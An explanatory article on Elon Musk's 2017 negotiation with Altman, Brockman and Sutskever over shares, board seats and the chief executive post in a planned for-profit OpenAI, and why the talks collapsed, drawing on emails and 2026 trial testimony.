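# Elon Musk's 2017 bid for majority control of a planned for-profit OpenAI

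## Why did OpenAI's founders want a for-profit company in 2017?

Between July and September 2017, the four leading founders of OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, negotiated over creating a for-profit company for the lab. Elon Musk, its largest donor at the time, wanted a majority of the shares and control of the board at the start. Two of his co-founders objected to the power this would give him, and on 20 September he ended the talks. He left the board in February 2018. In 2024 he sued OpenAI and two of the other founders. The case, which went to a jury in 2026, made much private correspondence from that summer public.

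### The lab, the people and the money

In 2017 OpenAI was only a nonprofit, an organisation that has no owners and must use its money for its stated purpose. A nonprofit can take gifts, but it has no ownership shares to sell, so people who put money in can't expect a return. The founders came to prefer a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company that has shareholders but also names a public purpose in its charter. They called it a "B-corp" in their emails.

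OpenAI had 55 people in July 2017. Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, co-chaired its board. Sam Altman, of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, had first proposed the lab to him in May 2015. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, and Ilya Sutskever, a researcher who had left Google, handled the technical work. Musk's associates Shivon Zilis and Jared Birchall acted as go-betweens with the lab. Zilis later sat on OpenAI's board, and Luciano-Adams (2026) identifies her as the mother of four of Musk's children. Birchall managed Musk's money and handled the donations.

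Those donations fell far short of the original promise. In 2015 Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce $1 billion and said he would cover whatever others did not. He later testified that he gave $38 million "in strict monetary terms", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Birchall testified that the total included $5 million a quarter for about a year, plus office rent, and that much of it went to computing, Courthouse News reported. OpenAI's March 2024 post *OpenAI and Elon Musk* put Musk's donations at less than $45 million and those from other donors at more than $90 million.

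By those numbers, Musk supplied less than a third of what the nonprofit ever raised. His share in 2017 was probably much higher. Brockman's private notes from that November, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), record Musk complaining that he "didn't expect to be 70% of the cash contributions". If he was roughly right, the lab's budget that year depended on his quarterly transfers.

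### Sutskever's argument about compute

The case for a company starts with two emails Sutskever wrote about compute, the founders' term for the hardware and running time used to train an AI system. OpenAI (2024) published both emails, with passages blacked out, in a December post titled *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. The lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI was under way at the time, and OpenAI chose which emails to include.

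In the email of 12 June 2017, he wrote that a lab can use a large cluster to run many experiments at once or to run one big experiment quickly, and he attributed 95% of progress to the big, fast experiments. He gave no measurement for this figure, which seems to be a rule of thumb. Until recently, he argued, a bigger cluster let a lab run more experiments but didn't make any single one faster, so a university could still compete with Google. Then several groups learned to spread one training run over hundreds of processors. An experiment a hundred times larger than one machine could handle now took about as long as a single-machine run, and the smallest cluster a lab needed to stay competitive had grown ten- to a hundredfold. He wrote that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training, within one or two months.

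His example was the lab's own project, a program that played the battle game Dota 2. Each experiment already used more than 1,000 processor cores, even for the simplified one-against-one version. The full five-a-side game would need runs at least ten times larger. Brockman later told the jury how the team had come to this view (Lawler and Lopatto, 2026). He said the first bot trained on 16 cores, and each week the team doubled the number and the bot got twice as good. They kept expecting the gains to taper off. This is a defendant's recollection nine years later, and "twice as good" is hard to define for a game, but the June email shows that the lab believed something very similar at the time.

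In an email of 12 July titled "The business of building AGI", Sutskever turned the observation into a plan. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. He wrote that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. He explained that researchers cannot keep the whole problem in their heads and improve on it if a run takes longer, and that they simply build a bigger model if it finishes sooner. A lab's hardware therefore determines how large a model its researchers can usefully work on, and so which discoveries they can make. He compared this to physics, where cleverness cannot make up for a particle accelerator that is too small.

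Sutskever conceded that several key ideas were still missing, including how a system could apply what it learned about one thing to another. But given the hardware, he wrote, "history indicates that the right algorithms will be found". His whole argument depends on that claim, which extrapolates from about five years of results. He had also changed his mind. In February 2016, answering Musk on the same subject, he had written that powerful ideas come from top people and that massive clusters "play a less important role".

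The numbers in the July email are of very different kinds:

| Figure | What kind of figure it was |
|---|---|
| OpenAI has 600 GPUs | A count of the lab's own machines |
| It needs 5,000, for $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year | A plan, with the cost given as an upper bound |
| Google Brain, one of Google's AI labs, has around 100,000; Facebook's lab has 15,000–20,000 | Estimates by an outsider |
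| AI hardware will get ten times faster each year for four to five years | A forecast |
| AGI can "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware" | A forecast, with no working shown |

Sutskever's other forecasts in the email help indicate how reliable the last two rows are. He expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years and OpenAI to solve adversarial examples (inputs doctored to fool a classifier) by the end of the following month, but neither happened. His Dota forecast, for which he had data, was off by only a few weeks.

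The cost of the 5,000 GPUs had little bearing on the lab's legal form, because buying them and running them for a year came to at most $18 million, and Musk alone had been giving at a rate of $20 million a year. But the sums grew quickly. By late August, Brockman and Sutskever wanted to raise much more than $100 million at the outset because they thought the data centre alone would cost that, according to a memo from Zilis to Musk in the compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In his November notes, Brockman put the need for 2018 at $150 million at most, and added that for the moment more dollars "wouldn't make us move faster".

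Donors might have covered even that. Two days after the talks failed, Zilis reported that Brockman and Sutskever believed a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions in gifts. Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. The case for a company therefore rested on spending beyond the next year, which would have to grow exponentially towards the $10 billion. No one in the correspondence thought gifts would cover that.

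According to OpenAI's March 2024 post, the founders realised in 2017 that they needed "billions of dollars per year". The July email doesn't use that phrase, but the two can be reconciled. Sutskever thought the hardware might be sufficient in as little as four years and the right algorithm would take another two to four. Spread evenly over those six to eight years, $10 billion is $1.25 billion to $1.7 billion a year, and an exponential budget would put most of the spending at the end.

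The $10 billion figure turned out to be far too low an estimate of what it would cost to stay in the field. Brockman testified in May 2026 that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing that year, up from roughly $30 million in 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). In March, OpenAI (2026) had announced $122 billion of committed capital from a single funding round. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reported another $11 billion in November and cited an earlier report of more than $665 billion in chip and data-centre commitments. A July company presentation put compute and infrastructure for 2026 to 2030 at about $856 billion, according to Financial Times figures in Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

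The figures are not directly comparable, because Sutskever estimated the cost of the hardware to build one kind of system, whereas OpenAI now also pays to run its models for a very large number of users. Still, a single year's computing bill is five times his estimate for the entire project. If anything, his error strengthens the founders' conclusion, because if donors could not cover $10 billion, they could not have covered a much larger sum.

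### Musk, Google and DeepMind

Musk had begun to doubt the nonprofit before Sutskever made these calculations, and for a different reason. OpenAI often quotes a November 2015 email in which he told Altman it was "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", a C corp being an ordinary company. He was objecting specifically to paying staff partly in Y Combinator stock, which he thought would muddle their incentives. In another email that month he proposed the opposite, an "independent, pure play 501c3", the tax code's term for a charity. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* lists both emails among the trial exhibits. Musk therefore had no settled objection to the nonprofit form when OpenAI was founded.

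Musk's motive was to compete with DeepMind, Google's London laboratory. That had been OpenAI's purpose from the start. OpenAI (2025), in its counterclaims against Musk, describes a dinner in July 2015 at which the founders discussed whether a new lab could catch up with DeepMind and keep pace. In a February 2016 email, Musk told Sutskever that DeepMind's chance of success was rising every year and that it was better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. In another email that year, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" (Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* quotes it at more length).

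In December 2016, Musk wrote to colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that OpenAI was not on a path to catch up. He thought making it a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move" because "Sense of urgency is not as high." This is the earliest sign in the exhibits that he regretted the structure. He did not mention money. He seems to have thought that people work with more drive in a for-profit company, though he offered no evidence. The message is hard to read as a bargaining move because he was writing to people outside OpenAI.

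Musk's response to the June compute email showed concern about cost. He thanked Sutskever for the update within 15 minutes, and the next morning proposed finding "the least expensive way to ensure compute power is not a constraint". OpenAI's timeline lists this line as part of the discovery that the lab would need billions of dollars. The line is compatible with that, but Musk mentioned neither billions nor a company in it, and there were cheaper ways to get compute. In September 2016, Microsoft had offered the lab $60 million of computing for $10 million. Musk said the promotional duties attached to the deal made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped them.

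Despite his worry about the lab's pace, Musk hired the researcher Andrej Karpathy away from OpenAI for Tesla that same June, remarking that "The OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me".

Together, Musk's fear and Sutskever's argument left the budget with no natural limit. Sutskever wanted the smallest cluster with which a lab could compete, and that depended on what Google bought. Even with 5,000 GPUs, OpenAI would have had only a twentieth of his estimate for Google Brain. So the last item on his July list was to "Lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage" through new chips that rivals could not get. He said this would bring a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". For anyone who believed that the first lab to succeed would set the terms for everyone else, running a good lab that came second had little value.

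Google could pay for AI research out of its profits, while OpenAI, as a nonprofit, depended on donations. In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy wrote to Musk that DeepMind's operating expenses in 2016 were about $250 million, excluding compute, and that its parent company, Alphabet, had a net income of about $20 billion.

Hiring was another reason. Sutskever wanted the lab to grow from 55 people to 200 by January 2020, and Brockman wrote in early 2018 that it was losing people "pretty much only on comp" (pay). Shares would have helped it recruit and keep staff. They would also have made the founders rich, and Brockman and Sutskever admitted in September 2017 that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions. I don't think personal gain was the main motive, since the compute argument came first and holds without it, but later public accounts of the lab's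 need for capital tend to leave out the founders' financial interest.

### From the July meeting to the Dota match

The founders' first recorded discussion of a change of structure was on 13 July 2017, the day after Sutskever's long email. Brockman met Musk and texted Zilis a summary that night. Musk had told them to do what they needed to do about GPUs, and they had also discussed a "reverse merger" with Cerebras, a startup designing AI chips. In a reverse merger, the company that is formally bought usually ends up running the combined business. Sutskever thought the Cerebras design, if real, was far ahead of Google's own chips, and he wanted exclusive access to it.

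Then, Brockman wrote, the conversation "turned into talking about structure". Musk said that a nonprofit had definitely been right early on but was perhaps not right now, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed "for a number of reasons", which Brockman did not list. These are Musk's views in Brockman's words, but Brockman wrote them down within hours for Musk's own liaison, who could have checked them. Musk was also still seeking donations. In the same text, Brockman mentioned that Musk was going to Sun Valley to ask someone, whose name OpenAI redacted, to donate.

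A week later, OpenAI was already working on the plan. Sutskever's 20 July update to Musk and Brockman listed "Designing the for-profit structure" and negotiating merger terms with Cerebras among the next tasks. The update is in the *OpenAI Email Archives* but not in OpenAI's December 2024 post.

The following morning, Musk forwarded a New York Times article on Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote. "Maybe another reason to change course." Brockman replied that he agreed completely and set out three stages: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit doing AI research and hardware from 2018, and then a government project, with a question mark for the date. Musk replied that he had a "tentative game plan" to discuss at the weekend.

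In its counterclaims, OpenAI cites Musk's email as evidence that he endorsed the change. The email is fair evidence that he was open to one, but concern about China cannot have been the cause, because Sutskever already had a for-profit on his task list the day before. Fear that another state will take the lab's work is a reason for secrecy or better security, but it is not obvious why a company would be harder to steal from than a charity. Brockman, not Musk, brought up the for-profit in that exchange, and OpenAI redacted the rest of Brockman's message.

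On 11 August, OpenAI's Dota program beat one of the world's best players in a one-on-one game. Musk wrote to all three co-founders that evening: "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event." He didn't say what the step was, and the line just before this passage is redacted. Creating the for-profit is by far the most likely meaning, given the previous month's correspondence and the six weeks of bargaining over a company that followed. The win gave the founders a public result to show investors, and the Dota project had already persuaded them of the value of compute.

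Altman's name is not on any of the July emails that OpenAI published, so they document the early agreement of only three founders. He was involved by September at the latest. In notes of a call that month, which OpenAI released in *The truth Elon left out*, Musk says he had never heard of a B-corp until Altman brought it up.

The same notes are the fullest record of what the founders had agreed in principle. Musk wanted to move from the nonprofit to an "essentially philanthropic" B-corp or ordinary company without losing the "moral high ground". Sutskever preferred a new entity bound to the mission over a nonprofit with a conventional company beside it, and Musk thought the new entity sounded better. The nonprofit would survive "in some form".

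The two sides of the lawsuit give nearly the same reason for wanting a for-profit company. Brockman testified that Musk wanted a new structure because a nonprofit would struggle to raise enough money (Cyprus Mail, 2026), and Musk said in his own court filing that the founders worried AGI would cost more than charitable donations could bring in. The founders had not yet agreed on who would own and run the company.

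## What did Musk ask for?

The bargaining after the Dota match was about shares in the new company, seats on its board and the post of chief executive. OpenAI says Musk demanded control in all three areas, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Musk himself set out his terms for the board in an email. Two of his aides described in writing the majority stake he sought, and he confirmed it under oath. Only his co-founders say he insisted on being chief executive, though they put this to him in writing at the time.

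### Shares

Brockman testified that the first proposal, in August 2017, was an equal split between the four founders, and that Musk rejected it (Lopatto and Lawler, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, 2026). In a memo from the same month, later a trial exhibit, Zilis told Musk that Brockman was relatively set on equal shares (The Verge, *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, 2026). On the stand, Musk called the demand for a four-way split "unfair" (Lopatto and Robertson, *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle*, 2026).

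Altman testified that Musk at first suggested 90% of the equity for himself, and that the number later softened but "always was a majority", according to Hairsine (2026), in *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*. The 90% figure comes from a defendant's memory of a conversation nearly nine years earlier.

A lower figure dates from the negotiation itself. On the evening of 4 September, Zilis texted Brockman that Musk "sounded fairly non-negotiable on his equity being between 50-60". OpenAI released the exchange in December 2024. Zilis was Musk's liaison and was writing privately, years before any lawsuit, so she had little reason to exaggerate. But she was giving her impression of how firm he sounded, and people often sound firmer in a negotiation than they turn out to be. Newsday (2026) reported that Musk repeatedly testified that he initially sought a majority, so that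 point is not in dispute.

The most exact figures are in a cap table, a list of who would own what share of the company, which Birchall emailed to Musk that September. According to The Verge, it listed 51.20% for Musk and 11.01% each for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. The remaining 15.77% was apparently for employees, with some assigned to the first staff by name and some held in reserve. Musk would have owned more than four and a half times as much as any other founder. The Verge's description mentions no shares for the nonprofit, which Musk had said should survive in some form.

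Birchall described the attachment as a tidier version of "the cap table that Ilya and Greg are proposing". If he was right, Brockman and Sutskever themselves proposed a majority for Musk, which is hard to reconcile with an account in which he demanded one and they refused. But 51.2% is just above the bottom of the range in Zilis's text, so they may well have been offering the least they thought he would accept.

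A second exhibit, another September email, complicates this. In it, Brockman sent Musk a cap table for approval, copying Altman and Sutskever. He said that he and Altman could invest a lot more than Sutskever. Sutskever could put in more than $2.5 million only if one or both of them lent him money against stock he owned. Musk replied, "Guys, you are pushing too hard here. I'm not ok with this."

The Verge's summary gives neither an exact date nor any percentages, so it is unclear whether this was the same table. The exhibit numbers from these months run roughly in order of date, with one exception, and by that order the exchange falls between late August and 13 September. In an email of 13 September, Musk praised the discussion "on the equity and board stuff" and said he had a really good feeling about it. That would be odd if he still thought they were pushing too hard, so the objection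 probably came first. Birchall's table could then be a revision that met his objection. It could also be the table Musk disliked, in which case he either thought 51.2% was too little or objected to something else in it, such as how much each founder would invest.

Musk tied his request for a majority to his funding, testifying that "if I'm providing almost all the money here", then initial control of a for-profit "would make sense", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* (2026). Altman agreed that Musk was proposing to put in a lot of money and that his name had a lot of brand value, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). But he objected that the proposed split didn't reflect the others' time and effort, and said he wanted to stand up for Brockman and Sutskever. Sutskever told the court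 that the push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me", Fortune (2026) reported.

Musk estimated that he had supplied 70% of the lab's cash, so on money alone his request for 51% was not outlandish. But he had given that cash as a gift, and only new money could buy shares. The summaries of both tables omit the amount he had in mind to invest.

His co-founders remember another reason. By OpenAI's account, Musk said on a call that he didn't care about equity personally but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. Brockman repeated the figure to the jury. In its January 2026 post, OpenAI added that Musk said he "needed and deserved" majority equity. All of this comes from one side of the lawsuit. One piece of support from 2017 is in Brockman's private notes from November, where he recorded Zilis saying that Musk would not put personal money on the line because he was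 "not going to give up on mars". The $80 billion figure isn't in the notes, but they show that people around Musk spoke of Mars as the first priority for his fortune.

Taken at face value, the Mars figure implies that the founders thought the company could be worth about $156 billion, since a 51.2% stake would then be worth $80 billion. (Newsday put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in April 2026.) Needing money for Mars is a reason to want a large economic interest, but not control, because a company can issue non-voting shares. OpenAI reports that Musk said he wanted control because he had suffered before from not having it.

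### The board

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, so someone with 51% of the votes can usually fill every seat. The founders were discussing a different arrangement, in which particular groups of shareholders would each have a fixed number of seats, so a majority of the shares would not necessarily bring control of the board. Brockman and Zilis noticed this in their texts of 4 September. One of them understood the proposal to mean that Musk would always get three seats or 25% of the seats, whichever was more, and that "all the power rests with the board". The next question was "So what power does having a certain % of shares have?"

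Sutskever then made an offer along these lines, with three seats for Musk and one each for himself, Brockman and Altman. With three of the six seats, Musk could have blocked a decision but not forced one through. One of the 4 September texts includes a guess that a 50% vote on an even-numbered board would mean no action.

Musk replied to Sutskever at 12:40 AM on 13 September, copying Brockman. He began "Sounds good", then asked for a fourth seat. Holders of Preferred A shares, the class for first-round investors, should appoint four directors, and he would own the large majority of that class. Holders of common stock, the ordinary shares, would elect the other three. Those seats would in practice belong to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever unless they left or lost the confidence of a huge percentage of the common stockholders. The cap table supports this, since the three would have held about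 two thirds of the common shares if Musk's whole stake was preferred stock and everyone else's was common.

Musk did not expect to fill his four seats at once, but wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company". He said this would soon change because the board would grow to 12 people, or probably 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". Each new lead investor or ally would probably bring a director, and the founders would add independent ones.

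The email is easier to judge beside the formula from the 4 September texts:

| Size of board | Musk's seats under the 4 September formula | Musk's seats under his 13 September email |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 (43%) | 4 (57%) |
| 8 | 3 (38%) | 4 (50%) |
| 12 | 3 (25%) | 4 (33%) |
| 16 | 4 (25%) | 4 (25%) |

At 16 directors the two are the same, and Musk called that 25% his "min comfort level". So the fourth seat gained him nothing on the large board he described as the goal. It mattered before then, above all on a board of seven, where it turned his minority into a majority.

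The eighth director would have ended Musk's majority, and the ninth would have ended his power to force a tie. But he also proposed that adding or removing a director should require the agreement of all but one of the existing directors. On a board of seven, two objections would be enough to keep a newcomer out, so Musk's four appointees could have blocked the enlargement that was supposed to reduce his power for as long as they liked. The email sets no date for the new directors and doesn't oblige anyone to approve them. Doubt about the transition had already come up in one of the 4 September texts, in a question about when the company would move to a traditional board, "if in fact transitions".

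The rule would also have protected the other three founders. Any two of them could have vetoed a candidate they thought was Musk's friend, so he could not have packed the board, and his four votes would have fallen short of the six needed to remove one of them. The rule is sensible for founders who don't quite trust each other, but it preserves the initial balance of power, and Musk would have started with a majority.

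Musk did not think any of this would matter much. He wrote that, in his experience, boards of good, smart people are reasonable, and a single vote almost never decides a real fight. He counted his co-founders as allies, so "we" would have seven of the 16 votes, and he added that if everyone else they had invited was truly against them, they should probably lose. His description fits many boards, but it is also a reason to think he didn't need the fourth seat he asked for.

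Newsday's trial coverage says Musk sought four of seven board seats, while Bloomberg's says he asked to appoint four directors to a board of 12. Both are correct, since the email covers the company at the start and after it has grown.

With the seats fixed, Musk's majority of shares mattered less than it first appears, and it was also thin. He would have held 512 of every 1,000 shares in Birchall's table. Issuing another 24 to other people for every 1,000 would have reduced him to exactly half, and those new shares would have made up only a little over 2.3% of the company. New investors would have had to value the company at about $4.3 billion to put in $100 million without taking a stake that large. Unless Musk bought new shares too, the first sizeable round of outside investment would almost certainly have taken him below 50%.

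But it would not have cost him a single director. His four seats came from the Preferred A shares, and issuing a later class of stock to someone else would leave his hold on that class untouched. When Musk testified about dilution, he was therefore describing two separate processes. His percentage of the shares would have fallen more or less automatically as the company raised money, whereas his share of the board would have fallen only if the directors, his own included, voted to let other people in. (The two sides still dispute whether his control would have been temporary.)

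### The chief executive

Boards normally appoint the chief executive by simple majority, so four of seven seats would have let Musk take the job or choose who got it. There is less evidence that he insisted on having it himself. In its December 2024 post, OpenAI supports its claim about the shares with a text message and its claim about the board with an email, but it provides no document for its statement that Musk "also told us he would need to be CEO". None of Musk's messages in the post mentions the title. OpenAI chose what to include and would presumably have used such a message if it had one.

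The best evidence is the email Brockman and Sutskever sent on 20 September to stop the process. They reminded Musk that he had said he "needed to be CEO of the new company" so that everyone would know who was in charge, though he had also told them he hated being a chief executive. They are unlikely to have invented this, because they were writing to Musk himself, and to Altman, about recent conversations, and they still hoped to work with Musk. In his angry replies minutes later, Musk didn't dispute the point, but he didn't address any other detail of the email either.

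Brockman gave the jury a similar account. He recalled a meeting at which Musk at first seemed open to Altman as chief executive, but in the end "said people needed to know he was in charge", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Brockman's testimony adds the detail about Altman, but it isn't independent confirmation, because he co-signed the 2017 email and the quoted words nearly match it. OpenAI wrote in January 2026 that Musk's proposal to lead and control the company got far enough that he suggested the others check references with people who had worked closely with him.

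Musk neither confirmed nor denied it on the stand. He said he thought they had discussed making him and Altman co-chairs, and he answered "I don't recall" about who would be chief executive, according to another entry in *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle*.

Altman also wanted to be CEO. In the same 20 September email, Brockman and Sutskever told Altman that they didn't understand why the title was so important to him and that his stated reasons had changed. According to Fortune, Musk and Altman both vied for the post. OpenAI's 2025 counterclaims list the title among Musk's demands but don't mention that Altman, its current chief executive, was the rival candidate.

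Another practical objection to Musk was that he was already running Tesla and SpaceX. According to Zilis's memo, Brockman and Sutskever were willing in August to give him more control if he spent more time on the company, or less control if he spent less time, but not more control for less time.

### The company Musk registered

Musk began setting up the company while these terms were still under discussion. On a call in September, he and Sutskever settled on a "B-corp" tied to the mission. According to notes of the call, Musk said the matter would be his "top priority" in the coming weeks. He promised to work out the details the next day, start the process and "make this happen as quickly as possible". He also asked about a name, and Sutskever wanted to keep OpenAI for continuity.

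Musk followed this up with a text to Zilis and others, quoted by The Verge, saying it was time to start on the "OpenAI B Corp, as I promised Greg and Ilya". Birchall then handled the paperwork on Musk's instructions. On 15 September, Delaware registered a public benefit corporation named Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. OpenAI compares the name to SpaceX's full name, Space Exploration Technologies Corporation.

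In court, Musk acknowledged that he had ordered the filing. He said it turned out not to be needed, and he described the 2017 talks about a for-profit as "brainstorming", Bloomberg reported. That word understates talks that had produced a cap table, a board plan and a registered company. The filing is good evidence that in September 2017 he was ready to put OpenAI's work into a for-profit company quickly.

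In its counterclaims, OpenAI presents the registration as the moment Musk "began implementing his plan" for sole control. His text suggests a more ordinary reason, that he was keeping a promise to the two men who would object five days later. Registering a company is also cheap and easy to abandon. A Delaware certificate of incorporation states how many shares a company may issue, but it doesn't have to name who will own them or run the business. Registration also doesn't move any staff, money or technology out of a nonprofit. The new company could have been used for an equal split among the founders just as easily as for a 51.2% stake for Musk.

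Altman was less involved in these last steps than Sutskever and Brockman. Musk had sent his board terms only to those two, and he ended the text about the B-corp with "Still no word from Sam Altman btw."

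## Why did the talks collapse?

Musk ended the talks nine minutes after Brockman and Sutskever warned him by email that the planned company could leave him in sole control of AGI. They had raised much the same concern with him through Zilis in August. He lost patience then too, and the lab's funding had been on hold since.

### The August meetings

The founders met at least twice in August 2017. After the Dota win on 11 August, Musk asked his co-founders to meet. According to The Verge, he offered "the haunted mansion" he had just bought near San Francisco as the venue and warned them about "party carnage". Brockman told the jury they found confetti and cups from the night before. Nobody reports a quarrel at this meeting.

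The quarrel came some weeks later, according to NBC News's *OpenAI co-founder says he feared Musk would 'physically attack' him*. TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* dates it to late August. WIRED's *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me* places it in the mansion, but seems to treat the two occasions as one.

The details of the quarrel come from Brockman, a defendant recalling it almost nine years later. He said the meeting started pleasantly. Musk had just given his co-founders Tesla Model 3 cars, and Sutskever had brought him a painting of a Tesla in return. When the others proposed equal shares in the new company, Musk was silent for several minutes, then said, "I decline." He stormed around the table, and Brockman thought Musk was going to hit him. Musk picked up the painting, asked when they would be leaving OpenAI, and said he would withhold funding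 until they decided what to do. That night Zilis phoned Brockman and Sutskever "to say it's not over".

NBC News describes the dispute as mainly about shares, while TechCrunch describes it as being about control. Piedmont Exedra reports that Brockman thought the shares mattered, but that control was the problem the negotiators could not solve.

Brockman also testified that the cars Musk offered felt like "buttering us up". He and Sutskever suspected this at the time. Their August 2017 texts included the line "Will a model 3 make you be willing to accept massively unfavourable terms?", MyJoyOnline reported. But Musk had first offered the cars in July, as thanks for their work, before any recorded bargaining over shares. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo mocked Brockman's account of the meeting as a complaint that Musk had been "mean".

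### A guarantee refused and a donation withheld

Zilis's August memo to Musk is a better guide to what divided him from Brockman and Sutskever, because she wrote it at the time and for him. She had met the two men and listed seven open questions. They wanted to know whether Musk required absolute control, or whether there could be a "creative overrule position" for when everyone else disagreed with him.

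Their non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad" agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI if the company created it. Power had to be spread after an initial two to three years, whatever happened to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever in the meantime. Without that last condition, the safeguard might have disappeared as soon as the three quit or lost their seats.

They were willing to let Musk control the company for its first two or three years, and Sutskever had forecast in July that AGI was at least six years away. But they wanted his control to have an end date. Musk replied that this was "very annoying", told Zilis to encourage them to go and start a company, and added, "I've had enough."

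The memo and the quarrel date from late August, and it isn't clear which came first. Either way, Musk's reply makes Brockman's testimony more believable, because in both Musk responds to a proposed limit on his power by inviting the others to leave.

The threat about money was also real. Later in August, Birchall told Musk that he had "held off" on the usual quarterly $5 million and asked whether to keep holding it. Musk said yes. Piedmont Exedra dates the end of the quarterly donations to 2018, but this email shows that the hold began in August 2017, weeks before the talks ended. Brockman called it a way to pressure the others. That is a natural reading, though Musk might also have paused his gifts because he didn't know whether the lab's leaders would stay. In either case, he had stopped paying much of the lab's budget by the time Brockman and Sutskever negotiated with him in September.

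### How close they came

The talks recovered quickly. Zilis said the founders went through more than 20 variations of the plan, TechCrunch reported. By 13 September Musk had a "really good feeling" about the discussions, and by 15 September the new company had been incorporated in Delaware. On 19 September, Brockman and Sutskever were considering their "final commitment", including a non-solicit agreement, a promise not to recruit colleagues after leaving. OpenAI says it "came close to accepting" Musk's terms.

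But nothing in those terms met the August demand, because Musk had attached no date to his promise that his control would be temporary.

### The "Honest Thoughts" email

On 20 September, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", which he and Brockman had both signed. They wrote that they had realised they were making a mistake and that they had been too afraid to raise their concerns.

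That was only partly true, since Zilis had told Musk in August that they were worried about control. They seem to have dropped the issue afterwards. Further down, they admitted that they had been "ready to sweep the long-term AGI control questions under the rug" while Altman "stood his ground". A week earlier, Musk had thought the terms were nearly settled. To him, they were reopening a point he had already refused to concede.

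They told him they would give up equity and personal control, and make themselves easy to fire, if that was what it took to work with him. Their objection was about what his control would mean for the world, and it had four steps:

- Control of the company would matter far more if it succeeded. They had been careless about this because it seemed "hubristic" to plan for success.
- Musk said he did not want to control the final AGI, but in the talks he had shown that absolute control was extremely important to him. He might therefore keep it "despite current intent to the contrary".
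- Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because a company on its way to AGI would be much more important than any individual in it.
- The founders could create some other structure that did not carry this risk.

Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. They concluded that it was therefore a bad idea to build a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to. This objection was hard for Musk to answer because he had helped found OpenAI in the belief that no one should have that power.

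None of the four founders seems to have doubted that control would matter more as AGI came closer. But the danger would be as great as they described only if one lab reached AGI well ahead of the others and its owners, rather than a government, decided what to do with it. Otherwise, a majority on one company's board would be worth much less. Brockman himself had listed a "government project" as the last stage of the plan in July.

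Sutskever and Brockman gave only one example as evidence of Musk's intentions, his insistence on being chief executive, and it was weak. A founder can want clear authority at the start and still mean to share it later, and Musk had described a future board on which he would have a quarter of the votes. They left out better evidence, which was his reaction in August to a binding end date on his control. If he really expected to give up control within a few years, he had little reason to object to one.

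Altman testified at the trial that Musk had said of his control, "maybe I should pass it to my children", according to Bloomberg. In its January 2026 post, OpenAI also says that Musk "surprised us" by talking about his children controlling AGI when the founders discussed succession. Both accounts come from the defence, and in Altman's version Musk first said he hadn't thought about it much. Brockman and Sutskever didn't mention the idea in September 2017, though it would have been a far more alarming example than the chief executive's title.

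Even if Musk was sincere, he could have changed his mind once the company was close to AGI, and the terms would not have bound him to what he said in 2017.

They were probably right that quitting would become a weak check. By Sutskever's own argument for compute, the more a lab's results depend on its machines, the less a departing researcher can take away. The non-solicit agreement would have weakened the check further by stopping them from recruiting their colleagues to a new lab. But in 2017 the threat to leave was still strong. Musk evidently thought so, because after reading the email he demanded a firm commitment to stay, which meant giving up the power he had told them to rely on.

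Brockman and Sutskever said a safer structure existed but did not describe one, which made it the least developed part of their case. Some possible elements were available, including the overrule provision, the fixed end date and Sutskever's six-seat board, but Musk had already reacted angrily to the end date and asked for a fourth seat. There may have been no arrangement that met their standard of safety and was also acceptable to Musk, who was expected to provide most of the money. That was still a good reason not to sign, but they gave Musk no alternative proposal to accept.

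They also had a smaller worry about Tesla. They expected Musk to buy the chip startup Cerebras through Tesla, whose duty to maximise shareholder returns did not fit OpenAI's mission.

### Their doubts about Altman and themselves

Brockman and Sutskever were nearly as blunt with Altman. They wrote that they had not been able to fully trust his judgments because they didn't understand his "cost function". In machine learning, a cost function is the quantity a program is trained to minimise, so they meant that they couldn't tell what he really wanted. They also asked why he wanted to be chief executive, whether AGI was truly his main motivation, and how it connected to his political goals.

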